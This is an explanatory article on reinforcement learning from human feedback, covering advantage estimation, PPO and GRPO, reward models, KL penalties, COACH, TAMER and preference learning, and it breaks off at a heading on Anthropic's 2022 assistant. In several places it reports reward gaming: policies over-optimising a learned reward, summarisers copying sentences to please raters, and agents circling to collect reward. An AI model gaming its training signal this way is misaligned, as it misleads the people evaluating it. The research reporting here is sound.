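# Human feedback as a training signal in reinforcement learning of language and multi-modal models

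## How human judgements enter reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods that train an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. In other kinds of reinforcement learning, software supplies the score, such as by counting points in a game or comparing a sum with the known answer. Many tasks, such as writing a clear explanation or making a good picture, have no formula for scoring the result, but most people recognise a good one when they see it. RLHF uses their judgements instead. Researchers tried the method on video games and simulated robots before they applied it to language models, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a basic recipe in which developers train a language model to answer questions, collect human preferences between answers,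 and train a second model to predict those preferences. They then adjust the language model so that the second model scores its answers higher.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using the advantage, which is the gap between an output's score and the model's average score. Training makes outputs that score above the average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Human feedback is useful to the extent that it makes the estimated advantages more accurate.

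### One prompt and four answers

Suppose a user asks a language model why the sky is blue, and the model writes four different answers. The answers differ because the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and draws one at random according to those probabilities. This rule is the policy, written π. The state, s, is the prompt and the text written so far, and the action, a, is whatever the model does next. An action can be a single token, but Lambert notes that many implementations treat the whole answer as one action, and this example does the same for simplicity.

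The four answers receive scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Each score is a reward, the number that expresses how good an outcome was. The value of the state, V(s), is the total reward to expect from there if the policy carries on as it is. For this prompt it is the average score over every answer that the policy might write, with likelier answers counting for more. Nobody can compute that average exactly, but the mean of the four scores, 0.5, is an estimate of it. A third quantity, Q(s,a), is the total reward to expect after one particular action. Nothing follows a finished answer, so its Q is simply its score. The advantage is the difference:

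A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

With 0.5 as the estimate of V, the answers have advantages of −0.3, 0, +0.1 and +0.2. If the model were better and averaged 0.8 on this prompt, the same four answers would all have negative advantages, and training should make them less likely.

Training changes the policy's parameters θ (the numbers inside the network) by a policy-gradient update:

θ ← θ + α · E[ A(s,a) · ∇ log π(a|s) ]

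Here ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction to move the parameters to make action a more probable, α is a small step size, and E is an average over sampled outputs. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the update should raise the probability of better-than-average actions and lower that of worse-than-average ones. They add that the algorithm has to estimate the advantage, which is unknown in practice.

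The baseline is the number that the algorithm subtracts from the reward. Without one, the algorithm would multiply by the raw reward. Each update would then push up the probability of all four answers, the best one somewhat more than the others. The policy would still improve on average because probabilities must sum to 1, but the updates would be very noisy. Subtracting a baseline b(s) removes much of the noise without changing the average update. Since the probabilities of all actions sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero, the average of b(s) · ∇ log π(a|s) over the policy's own actions is zero. This holds for any baseline that does not depend on the action.

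A poor baseline of this kind adds noise, which averages out with more samples. A score that is consistently wrong in the same direction biases the update. Schulman and colleagues call bias more pernicious than noise because it can lead the algorithm to a poor solution even with unlimited samples.

### Where the baseline comes from

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns the baseline. A value model predicts V(s), and training reduces the squared difference between its prediction and the return that followed. Because the model makes a prediction at every token, PPO can give different parts of one answer different advantages. If the predicted value is 0.50 before a sentence and 0.65 after it, with no reward in between, the sentence gets an advantage of about +0.15. A setting called λ controls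 how much the estimate relies on these predictions. At λ = 0 it uses only the next prediction, which gives low variance but carries over any error in the value model. At λ = 1 it uses the rewards that actually followed, which removes that source of bias but adds noise. The value model takes a lot of memory and compute because it is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that it is also hard to train well when the only reward arrives at the last token. Developers often initialise it from a model that is already trained, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes starting it as a copy of the model that scores the answers.

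*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question (64 in the DeepSeek experiments), and the baseline is their average score. GRPO then divides each answer's difference from the baseline by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages in the example become roughly −1.60, 0, +0.53 and +1.07. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so GRPO penalises a good sentence in a bad answer along with the rest. The division also enlarges the advantage of a rare correct answer. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates that a lone correct answer among 16 gets an advantage of about 3.87, against 1 for a correct answer in a group that is half right, although both earned the same reward. If the lone success did not come from sound reasoning, the update strongly reinforces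 something that will not work again. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the mean without dividing, as in the four-answer example.

GRPO depends on differences between the rewards within a group. If a rater gives all four answers 0.6, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, even if the rater scored the answers carefully. *OR Else* (2026) notes more generally that how informative a group estimate is varies with group size and the diversity of rewards.

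Both algorithms also limit how far one batch of answers can move the policy. They compare the probability of an action under the current policy with its probability when the model produced it, and they maximise

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

where ρ is the ratio of the two probabilities and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% more probable, that batch gives it no further push. The limit applies to the ratio and leaves the advantage alone, so a badly wrong advantage still enters the first step at full size.

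### From comparisons to scores

The example took its scores for granted. People are not good at producing such numbers. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early trials that raters had trouble making consistent fine distinctions on an absolute scale, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores. A comparison records only which of two outputs a person preferred. To turn many of them into scores, developers train a reward model r(x,y), which takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a number. The usual link between the number and the human choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

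P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x,y₁) / ( exp r(x,y₁) + exp r(x,y₂) )

The probability that one output is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, rewards of 0.7 and 0.2 give about 62%, and a gap of about 2.2 gives 90%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output) over all the comparisons.

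In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this formula to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and took three to five seconds to pick the better clip in each pair. The researchers likened the reward to the Elo rating in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. To allow for careless clicks, they assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Without this assumption, one mistake on an obvious pair could badly distort the fitted rewards.

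Predicted choices depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward does not change the predictions. Christiano and colleagues therefore call the position of the rewards underdetermined and normalize them to a mean of zero. The constant does not affect the advantages, because the baseline contains the same constant and is subtracted from the reward. GRPO removes the constant immediately for each prompt, while PPO's value model first has to learn it.

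Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four continuations at a time and asked for the best, which spreads the effort of reading the prompt over more options. The formula extends to four options by putting all four exponentials in the denominator. The resulting data are noisy. The researchers picked the same option as each other about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, and agreed with the hired raters only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Raters disagree most about outputs of similar quality, and a reward model trained on samples from a single policy has to learn from many such pairs.

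### Keeping the policy near its starting point

A reward model is reliable only on outputs like those it learned from. Optimise hard enough against it and the policy finds outputs that it overrates, so that the learned score goes on rising while true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. The standard precaution is a penalty on the distance between the policy and a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning:

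maximise E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. For a single output, the reward becomes r(x,y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). Most of the runs in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* use β = 0.05. At that value, if the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference model to write the answer with score 0.7, the penalty is 0.05 × log 10, or about 0.115, and the answer's reward falls to 0.585. If the probability of the answer with score 0.6 has not changed, that answer now has the higher reward, so the policy learns from a different order than the one people gave.

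Ziegler and colleagues list several purposes for the penalty. It keeps the outputs varied and holds the policy in the region where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, while raters judged only style. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, applies the penalty at each token to limit over-optimisation. *DeepSeekMath* moves it from the reward to the loss, so that the advantages contain only the scores. In either arrangement, a weaker penalty lets the policy follow the reward model further, which helps only if the reward model is reliable. The experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* are consistent with this, as lowering β, the penalty's weight, benefited runs with 70-billion-parameter reward models but not runs with smaller ones.

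### Where a person can enter

A trainer can score an action directly, with a button or a number. The algorithm can treat the score as a reward and subtract a baseline, or it can treat the score as an advantage, on the theory that people rate a learner against what it usually does. Either way, the judgement enters the update without passing through a reward model, so somebody has to watch the agent. Christiano and colleagues considered direct scoring too demanding of human time for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They used a reward model instead, with people giving feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions and the model scoring the rest.

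Comparing outputs is easier for the rater than scoring them, but it provides less information. A rater who prefers the answer at 0.6 to the answer at 0.5 has only ordered the two. Even a complete ranking of all four answers would not show which of them beat the policy's average, because a ranking has no zero point. Comparisons alone therefore don't determine the sign of each advantage, which also depends on the baseline.

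A comment in words can identify which part of an answer is wrong, while a score or a ranking cannot. For example, "The part about the ocean is wrong" may apply to only one sentence, and an algorithm that could use this comment would lower the advantage of that sentence only. But the update needs a number for each action, so another step must turn the comment into scores or a better answer, and that step can introduce errors.

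Users also give feedback without being asked for a judgement when they press a thumbs-down, copy the answer, ask again or leave. Ziegler and colleagues mention earlier work that trained dialogue systems on such implicit preferences. These reactions are plentiful and cheap to collect, and they come from the system's own users. However, they may also reflect the user's mood or hurry, and they come only from those who chose to react.

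Finally, a person can supply a correction, meaning a better output or action to replace the model's own. Ziegler and colleagues cite a dialogue project that asked people what the system should have said and then trained on the replies by ordinary imitation. A correction can show the policy something it would almost never have tried, which scoring its own attempts cannot do. Corrections fit less neatly into the formulas above, because a group average estimates V only if the policy wrote the answers. Adding an excellent human answer to the group raises the baseline above what the policy achieves, which makes the model's own decent answers look worse than average.

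The timing of feedback also matters. Offline feedback comes from one round of judgements on an old model's outputs, while online feedback is collected on the model's outputs as it changes. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation tasks, raters preferred the policy trained with online feedback to the one trained offline 71% of the time. They had no clear preference in the simpler style tasks, perhaps because those tasks needed so little data.

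### One corrected score

In the earlier example with four answers, a person reads the first, which has a score of 0.2, and sees that the score is a mistake because the answer is the best of the four and deserves 0.9. Correcting the score raises the mean from 0.5 to 0.675.

| Answer | Score before | Advantage before | Score after | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.9 | +0.225 |
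| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.175 |
| 3 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.6 | −0.075 |
| 4 | 0.7 | +0.2 | 0.7 | +0.025 |

Correcting one score has changed all four advantages. The first answer goes from the most discouraged to the most encouraged. The third, whose score did not change, goes from encouraged to discouraged, and the fourth keeps its sign but loses most of its magnitude. In a group of G answers, raising one score by d raises that answer's own advantage by d(1 − 1/G) and lowers each of the others by d/G. With four answers, the others lose 0.175 each. With 64, they would lose about 0.011 each, and few would change sign. Under PPO, the correction would at first change only the first answer's advantage, because the baseline comes from the value model, which shifts later as it trains on the new score.

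If a generous rater gives every answer 0.1 more, the mean also rises by 0.1 and the advantages stay at −0.3, 0, +0.1 and +0.2. A rater's general leniency therefore has no effect on the advantages as long as the same rater scores the whole group. But if a lenient rater scores two of the answers and a strict one scores the other two, the difference between the raters affects the advantages, and the policy learns from it as though it were a difference in quality.

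The correction was an improvement only if the person was right. If the first answer deserves 0.9, the uncorrected scores gave the correct sign to only one answer in four. If it deserves 0.2, the person's mistake has made every estimate in the group less accurate.

### Measuring whether an estimate is better

Advantage estimates can be compared by their sign, order, bias and variance. Sign agreement is the share of outputs for which the estimated and true advantages are both positive or both negative. A wrong sign trains the policy in the wrong direction on that output. Order is correct when better outputs get higher advantages than worse ones. Answers to the same prompt share nearly the same baseline, so a poor baseline can make their signs wrong but hardly affects their order, and mistakes in order almost always come from the scores. Bias is the average error over many repeated estimates,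 and variance measures the spread of those estimates around their own average. If the scores of a policy's answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean score of four answers typically differs from the true mean by about 0.1. The third answer's estimated advantage of +0.1 in the original group is no larger than this error, so its sign is uncertain. With 64 answers, the typical error is 0.025.

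All of these need a true advantage for comparison, which usually doesn't exist for human judgements. Researchers get round this by replacing the human rater with a known reward function, as Christiano and colleagues did in part of their experiments, or by using tasks with checkable answers, where a very large sample shows what the policy achieves.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the group estimate of advantage on mathematics problems with right and wrong answers. The estimate's average error is zero over all groups. But when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every answer has an advantage of zero and the group drops out of training. Among the remaining groups, the average error is not zero. If the policy solves a hard problem 10% of the time and each group has eight answers, about 43% of groups contain no correct answer.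 The average success rate in the others is about 18%, so the baseline is too high, and the advantage estimates too low, by nearly 0.08. On easy problems, the estimates are too high. Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove this bias.

It is less clear how much harm this bias does. The groups that drop out would have contributed nothing to the update anyway. Lambert shows that subtracting the group mean is the same, up to a constant factor, as comparing each answer with the average of the other answers, which gives an unbiased gradient. So the average update for a single prompt can still point in the right direction even when the advantages in the surviving groups are biased. Yang and colleagues report that their remedy, which gives more weight to hard problems, improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. This is stronger evidence that the remedy works than that the bias was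 the problem, since giving hard problems more weight might help for other reasons.

Either the advantage estimator or the policy loss can change the result, so a better final model does not by itself show that the advantages got better. *OR Else* treats the two as separate design choices. In the 2017 PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues changed only the rule that limits each update and tested the versions on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was −0.39 without any limit and 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2.

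Final scores can also mislead when the same kind of rater supplies both the training signal and the test. The summarisation models of Ziegler and colleagues beat human-written reference summaries in the raters' judgement, mostly by copying whole sentences from the article. Copying is a safe way to be accurate, and some raters seem to have used it as a quick test of accuracy. The policy had learned what those raters rewarded, and Ziegler and colleagues warned that good scores from the same raters could not show whether the raters' judgements captured what the researchers cared about.

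## Trainers rating actions as they happen

The simplest way to use a person's judgement is to let them watch a learner and press a button when it does something good or bad. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, call this evaluative feedback and compare the trainer to a sports coach, whose comments help an athlete even though the coach could not match the performance. It is hard to decide what a button press means. It could be a reward for what just happened, an estimate of the action's long-run worth, or a judgement of how the action compares with what the learner usually does, which is called an advantage. An algorithm that misreads the ratings can learn the wrong thing even from a careful trainer.

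### TAMER and ratings that stay fixed

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) trained an agent to predict the trainer's rating of each action and take the action with the highest predicted rating. In Tetris, the agent cleared more than 50 lines a game on average by its third game, and it learned about ten times as fast as the best agents without a trainer. According to a project page from the University of Texas at Austin, TAMER ignores an action's later consequences. It sets the discount factor γ to 0, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step it lies in the future.

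TAMER can choose actions by their immediate ratings alone if the trainer has already considered the consequences. Each rating then estimates how good the action is in the long run, assuming good behaviour afterwards, and should not depend on the learner's skill. This avoids the risk that an agent learns to go round in circles collecting praise, as it can when ratings are treated as ordinary rewards. But it relies on the trainer giving the same action the same rating throughout training.

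### The dog-training study

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people's ratings of an action depend on the learner's current policy. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as the learner improves, but tiredness could explain that. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore looked for a change in the sign of the rating, which tiredness would not produce.

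Researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told participants that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed them examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the participant moved a slider whose labels ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The researchers coded the answers from −50 to 50, with 0 for doing nothing.

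The dog never learned. It behaved as assigned for two episodes, and in the third it always took the alright route. All three groups therefore rated the same first step in the third episode, having seen different behaviour in the first two. If the earlier episodes count as the dog's policy, the sign of the true advantage is easy to work out.

| Behaviour in the first two episodes | True advantage of the alright step | Mean rating | Median rating |
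|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | positive | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | zero | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | negative | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. Ratings from the group with the bad dog differed reliably from those of both other groups, which did not differ reliably from each other. This is good evidence that ratings are policy-dependent, meaning they change with the learner's behaviour.

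The experiment is weaker evidence that the ratings are advantages. If they were, an alright dog taking its usual route would have been rated about zero, because it was doing no better or worse than usual. Instead, participants punished it at least as harshly as they punished a good dog that had got worse. They may have been comparing the dog partly with its own past and partly with the route they wanted. Individual ratings also varied a lot. The ratings of the bad dog when it improved had a median of 24 but a mean of only 9.8, so some participants must have punished it.

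### Putting the rating where the advantage goes

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm for ratings of this kind, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH). In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy and the critic is a value model that supplies the advantage estimates. COACH puts the trainer's rating f in the critic's place:

θ ← θ + α · f · ∇ log π(a|s)

The algorithm uses no reward model or separate baseline. Its update follows the policy gradient on average if the average rating equals Q(s,a) minus any amount that depends only on the state, because subtracting such an amount, like subtracting a baseline, does not bias the update. A trainer can therefore be strict in one situation and lenient in another, as long as the average ratings of the actions within each situation differ by the right amounts. Under this condition, the algorithm converges to a local optimum,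 a policy that small changes cannot improve.

A robot reaches a junction where one turn is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. If it takes the better turn with probability p, the value of the junction is p. The advantage is then 1 − p for the better turn and −p for the worse one.

| How often the robot takes the better turn | Advantage of the better turn | Advantage of the worse turn |
|---|---|---|
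| 10% | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| 50% | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 90% | +0.1 | −0.9 |

MacGlashan and colleagues describe three rating habits from animal training that follow this pattern. One is diminishing returns, where the trainer praises a good action less as it becomes routine, just as the advantage of the better turn falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Another is differential feedback, where the size of the rating reflects how much better or worse the action is than usual. If the robot turns correctly nine times in ten, a mistake should get a negative rating nine times as large as the praise for a correct turn.

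In policy shaping, a trainer praises a mediocre action while it improves on what the learner usually does, and punishes it once the learner usually does better. Suppose a robot at a junction can take turns worth 0, 0.5 and 1. While the robot almost always takes the worthless turn, the value of the junction is near 0, and the middling turn has an advantage of about +0.5. Once the robot almost always takes the best turn, the value is near 1, and the middling turn has an advantage of about −0.5. Praising the middling turn at first and punishing it later are therefore both correct.

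With two possible turns, a trainer could instead always rate the correct one 1 and the wrong one 0 and produce the same average update. The update would come from different actions, though. For a simple policy that has one adjustable preference between the turns and chooses correctly 90% of the time, advantage ratings draw nine-tenths of the average update from the rare mistakes, so little is lost if the trainer gets bored and stops praising correct turns. With ratings of 1 and 0, the whole update comes from praise, and learning would stop without it.

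TAMER has trouble with diminishing returns because it predicts the rating itself. As the best turn becomes routine, trainers rate it closer to 0, while the middling turn may still have an old rating of +0.5 in the data. The agent would then choose the middling turn. COACH uses each rating only to raise or lower the action's probability, so a small positive rating still makes the action more likely.

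### COACH on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose among five movements every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer gave ratings of −1, +1 or +4 with a Nintendo Wii controller. A person cannot rate each movement separately at that speed. The paper cites a typical reaction time of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, during which the robot makes 6 to 24 further choices.

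COACH deals with this in two ways. It assigns each rating to the action taken six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a running sum of the directions ∇ log π for past actions, which is multiplied by λ at each step so that older actions get less credit. The rating multiplies the whole trace. For ratings of −1 and +1, λ was 0.95, so an action one second older than the target got about a fifth as much credit. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so the rating could reinforce a long sequence of behaviour, with an action one minute older than the target still getting more than four-fifths as much credit.

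The robot learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes. Three were fairly simple: following a pink ball, approaching it when it was far away and retreating when it was near, and hiding from it. For the fourth, the trainer taught the robot to approach a ball and turn away, then taught it to do the same with a cylinder. When both were present, the robot went back and forth between them. For the fifth, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and gave a single rating of +4. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

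TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but not the two combined ones, and it tended to forget what it had learned earlier. In one test, MacGlashan and colleagues gave it many quick rewards for staying still near the ball, then trained it to move forward near the cylinder. With both objects present, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded this once, it moved forward. The single reward was smaller than the total of the earlier rewards, so it lowered TAMER's predicted rating for staying still below its prediction for moving forward.

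The unlearning test shows the mechanism clearly. The wider comparison is less conclusive because its results are qualitative and one of the paper's authors did all the training, deliberately using the habits that COACH supports. Nobody measured how often the ratings had the same sign as the true advantages.

### Deep COACH

The first COACH experiments used image features that the researchers designed by hand. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, adapted the method to a neural network that takes raw images from the game Minecraft. Their version, Deep COACH, accepts only ratings of −1, 0 and +1, where 0 means that the trainer did nothing. Its update, leaving out a term described below, is

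e ← λ · e + ρ · ∇ log π(a|s)

θ ← θ + α · f · e

Here e is the eligibility trace and ρ is the ratio of new to old probability, as in PPO. The algorithm shifts each rating back by one step, which is slightly over a second. It then stores the rating with up to ten steps of the behaviour before it, and trains repeatedly on random batches of these windows. With λ at 0.35, the step before the rated one gets about a third as much credit as the rated step, and the step before that gets about an eighth as much.

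These ratings preserve the sign of the advantage but lose its size. In the junction example, +0.5 and +0.1 both become +1. The ratings can reflect diminishing returns only if the trainer presses the button less often, but the algorithm cannot distinguish a trainer who finds an action average from one who has looked away. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews a possible way round this, reading reactions from brain activity. When a person sees an error, a recognisable signal appears within about half a second, without the person deciding to respond. The signal is noisy, and software has to separate it from other brain activity.

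Old ratings can also become outdated, and the ratio ρ does not fix this because it corrects only for the change in how likely the policy is to take an action. If a trainer praised the middling turn when the robot performed poorly, the stored +1 will have the wrong sign once the robot performs well. Deep COACH sometimes forgot what it had learned after training on stored windows, but it usually recovered within a few more updates.

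A third source of error is that the trainer cannot see the policy. Deep COACH always takes the most probable action, so that its behaviour is easy to follow. It also adds a term to the update that keeps the probabilities fairly even, so that a few ratings can quickly change which action is most probable. If the policy gives the better turn a 60% chance, the robot takes it every time and the trainer sees nothing to correct, even though the true advantage of that turn is still +0.4. The trainer is therefore rating the agent against behaviour that does not match its probabilities.

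Arumugam and colleagues tested the agent on walking to a gold block and patrolling the edge of a room clockwise. It learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 ratings. They compared it with *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), a version of TAMER that uses deep neural networks. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block reliably, but it needed many ratings before its behaviour changed, and on patrol it kept stopping. The original COACH, with a simpler policy, did poorly on both tasks.

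Trainers gave Deep COACH fewer ratings as it improved, and on the gold-block task most of the ratings were negative and came early. If trainers had rated every action by its advantage, the ratings would have been more balanced, because advantages average zero over the policy's own actions. The trainers were two of the paper's authors, and the network had learned to compress 10,000 images of the room before anyone rated it. The experiment therefore shows that a few expert ratings can be enough, but not how well ordinary users would do.

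### When trainers use a different scheme

A trainer might rate actions by something other than advantage. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of rating. Reward feedback gives the immediate reward for the step. Policy feedback is 1 if the action is the one the trainer wanted and 0 otherwise. Advantage feedback compares the action with the learner's current behaviour.

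Shah and colleagues show that COACH can settle on a poor policy under reward feedback because it ignores the discount factor γ. In their example, going right earns 10 almost at once, while going left earns about 4 at first and 14 in total. Going left is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH behaves as though γ were 1 and always goes left. They say COACH has the same flaw under policy feedback. In the abstract, they write that COACH can also be sub-optimal under advantage feedback, but in the body they accept MacGlashan and colleagues' argument that it should converge in that case.

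Episodic COACH (E-COACH) corrects COACH by multiplying each update by γ raised to the number of steps since the episode began. It also removes the fading from the eligibility trace, so every action receives credit for all the ratings that follow it. Under reward feedback, the algorithm needs the sum of these later ratings because an action's Q-value includes future rewards. Under advantage feedback, the later ratings average to zero because the policy's future actions are on average neither better nor worse than usual. They add noise but no bias, so the same rule works for both kinds of feedback. Under policy feedback, only the trainer's intended behaviour earns a rating of 1 at every step, so maximising the total leads to that behaviour.

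The proofs assume a perfectly consistent trainer. In general, they guarantee that E-COACH reaches a local optimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is also zero. In a 10-by-10 grid world, E-COACH maximised reward under all three schemes, while TAMER failed under reward feedback and struggled with advantage feedback. Shah and colleagues do not cover a trainer who mixes the schemes, as the participants in the dog study may have done.

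### Comparisons as statements about regret

The same question arises when people compare two clips of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues assume in their reward models that a rater prefers the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, call this total the partial return and argue that people rarely judge clips by it. In their example, each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two clips that are both two steps long have the same partial return, −2, even if the agent heads for the goal in one and away from it in the other. A model based on partial return predicts that raters would choose between them at random.

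The alternative is regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. It uses the optimal advantage A*, whose baseline is the state's value under the best policy. The best action in any state has an optimal advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative one. A clip's regret is the sum of its optimal advantages with the sign reversed. The preference model is still the Bradley-Terry formula, but with each clip's negated regret in place of its reward.

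In the example, the clip that heads for the goal has a regret of 0 and the other a regret of 4, so the model predicts that 98% of choices would favour the first. Knox and colleagues cite their own 2022 work, in which this model fitted human preferences better than partial return and needed fewer comparisons.

Unlike the advantage in COACH, the optimal advantage does not change as the learner improves. This difference does not affect a comparison of two final answers to the same prompt, because the baseline cancels. It can matter for actions with later consequences, because a risky first move may be excellent for an expert but bad for the current policy. A rater who imagines expert play afterwards will favour such a move too early.

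### Using a learned advantage as a reward

If people do choose by regret, a reward model trained on their comparisons learns an estimate of A*, which developers then maximise as though it were a reward. Knox and colleagues found that this does little harm when the estimate is exact. The best action in every state earns 0 and no action earns more, so an agent can only reach the highest possible total, 0, by taking the best action each time. The best policies are therefore the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount factor. Learning can also be faster, because an action's immediate score already includes its consequences. In grid worlds, an agent trained on the learned advantage needed less experience than one trained on the true reward.

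Comparisons leave a constant in the learned scores undetermined. The constant cancels when every episode has the same length, but it matters when the agent can decide how long an episode lasts. For example, a maze might have a large prize at one exit, a smaller prize at a nearer exit, and no penalty for wandering. If the learned scores are all 0.1 too high, an agent that treats them as rewards can earn 0.1 per step by walking in circles, so it never leaves. If the scores are 0.1 too low, the agent loses 0.1 per step and may take the nearer exit. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action in each state has neither problem.

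Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests in small grid worlds to see when the two uses of the scores would give different results. They predicted that a loop with a positive total score would keep the agent from finishing and that a loop with a negative total score would push it to finish. Performance differed between the two uses in 75 tests, and the prediction was right in 73 of them. Adding clips that continue past the end of an episode, where nothing more happens, brought the highest score in each state closer to 0 but did not hold it at 0. All the preferences came from a program that followed the regret model, so the tests show what happens if that model is right.

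Their analysis offers another interpretation of RLHF for chatbots. Developers usually train the reward model on single replies and maximise the score of each reply separately, although a conversation has many turns. If the score is a reward, this method ignores how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. If the score is an optimal advantage, the rater has already taken that effect into account, so the method is correct. The second interpretation depends on raters thinking ahead, which the experiments did not test.

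### Learning the policy straight from comparisons

If the comparisons already contain advantages, it may be possible to skip the reward model. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, do this with a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied as well as for earning reward. In that setting, the optimal advantage of an action is proportional to the logarithm of its probability under the best policy:

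A*(s,a) = α · log π*(a|s)

In this formula, α sets how much variety counts. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) replaces each advantage in the regret model with α · log π(a|s), the policy's log-probability for the action multiplied by α. It scores each clip by summing these terms over its steps, with later steps discounted, and trains the policy to predict which clip the person chose. For two single actions and α = 1, a policy that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 predicts that people will prefer the first 90% of the time. If people prefer it more often, training raises its probability. The method also removes the undetermined constant, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and so their logarithms can't all increase by the same amount.

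Hejna and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular way to train language models on comparisons without a reward model, is a special case of contrastive preference learning (CPL). In this case, the two clips being compared are single actions taken from the same state, such as two answers to one prompt.

The main experiments used six simulated robot-arm tasks. The researchers recorded policies that succeeded about half the time, cut the recordings into clips of 64 steps, and labelled the comparisons with the advantage estimates of an expert agent that always succeeded. They compared CPL with a method that first learns a reward model and then a policy from the same recordings. When the policies received object positions directly and each clip appeared in only one comparison, CPL did better on five of the six tasks. With camera images and equally few comparisons, the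 two were about equal on most tasks. CPL trained 1.6 times as fast and had less than a quarter of the parameters.

When data is limited, many different policies can explain the same comparisons, including some that favour unrecorded actions. Hejna and colleagues therefore gave the rejected clip less weight in the formula, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

Hejna and colleagues also tested CPL on 100 or 500 human preferences about simulated walking and hopping robots. With so few preferences, they first trained a model to predict the person's choices and used it to label many more comparisons. On one hopping dataset, CPL scored 109, against 89 and 87 for two methods that learn a reward model. On one walking dataset, it scored 48, against 72 and 77. They suggest that the walking preferences may not fit the regret model, because they came from a single person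 who had planned rules for choosing between clips.

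## Anthropic's 2022 assistant and its weekly rounds of comparisons

In 2022, the AI company Anthropic trained a chat assistant on comparisons by paid raters, who talked to it and chose between pairs of its answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers used these comparisons to train a new assistant, whose answers the raters then compared. This cycle eventually repeated about once a week. The models, with up to 52 billion parameters, are now several generations old, but the paper is still useful as a detailed record of what can go wrong with preference data.

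### What the raters saw and chose

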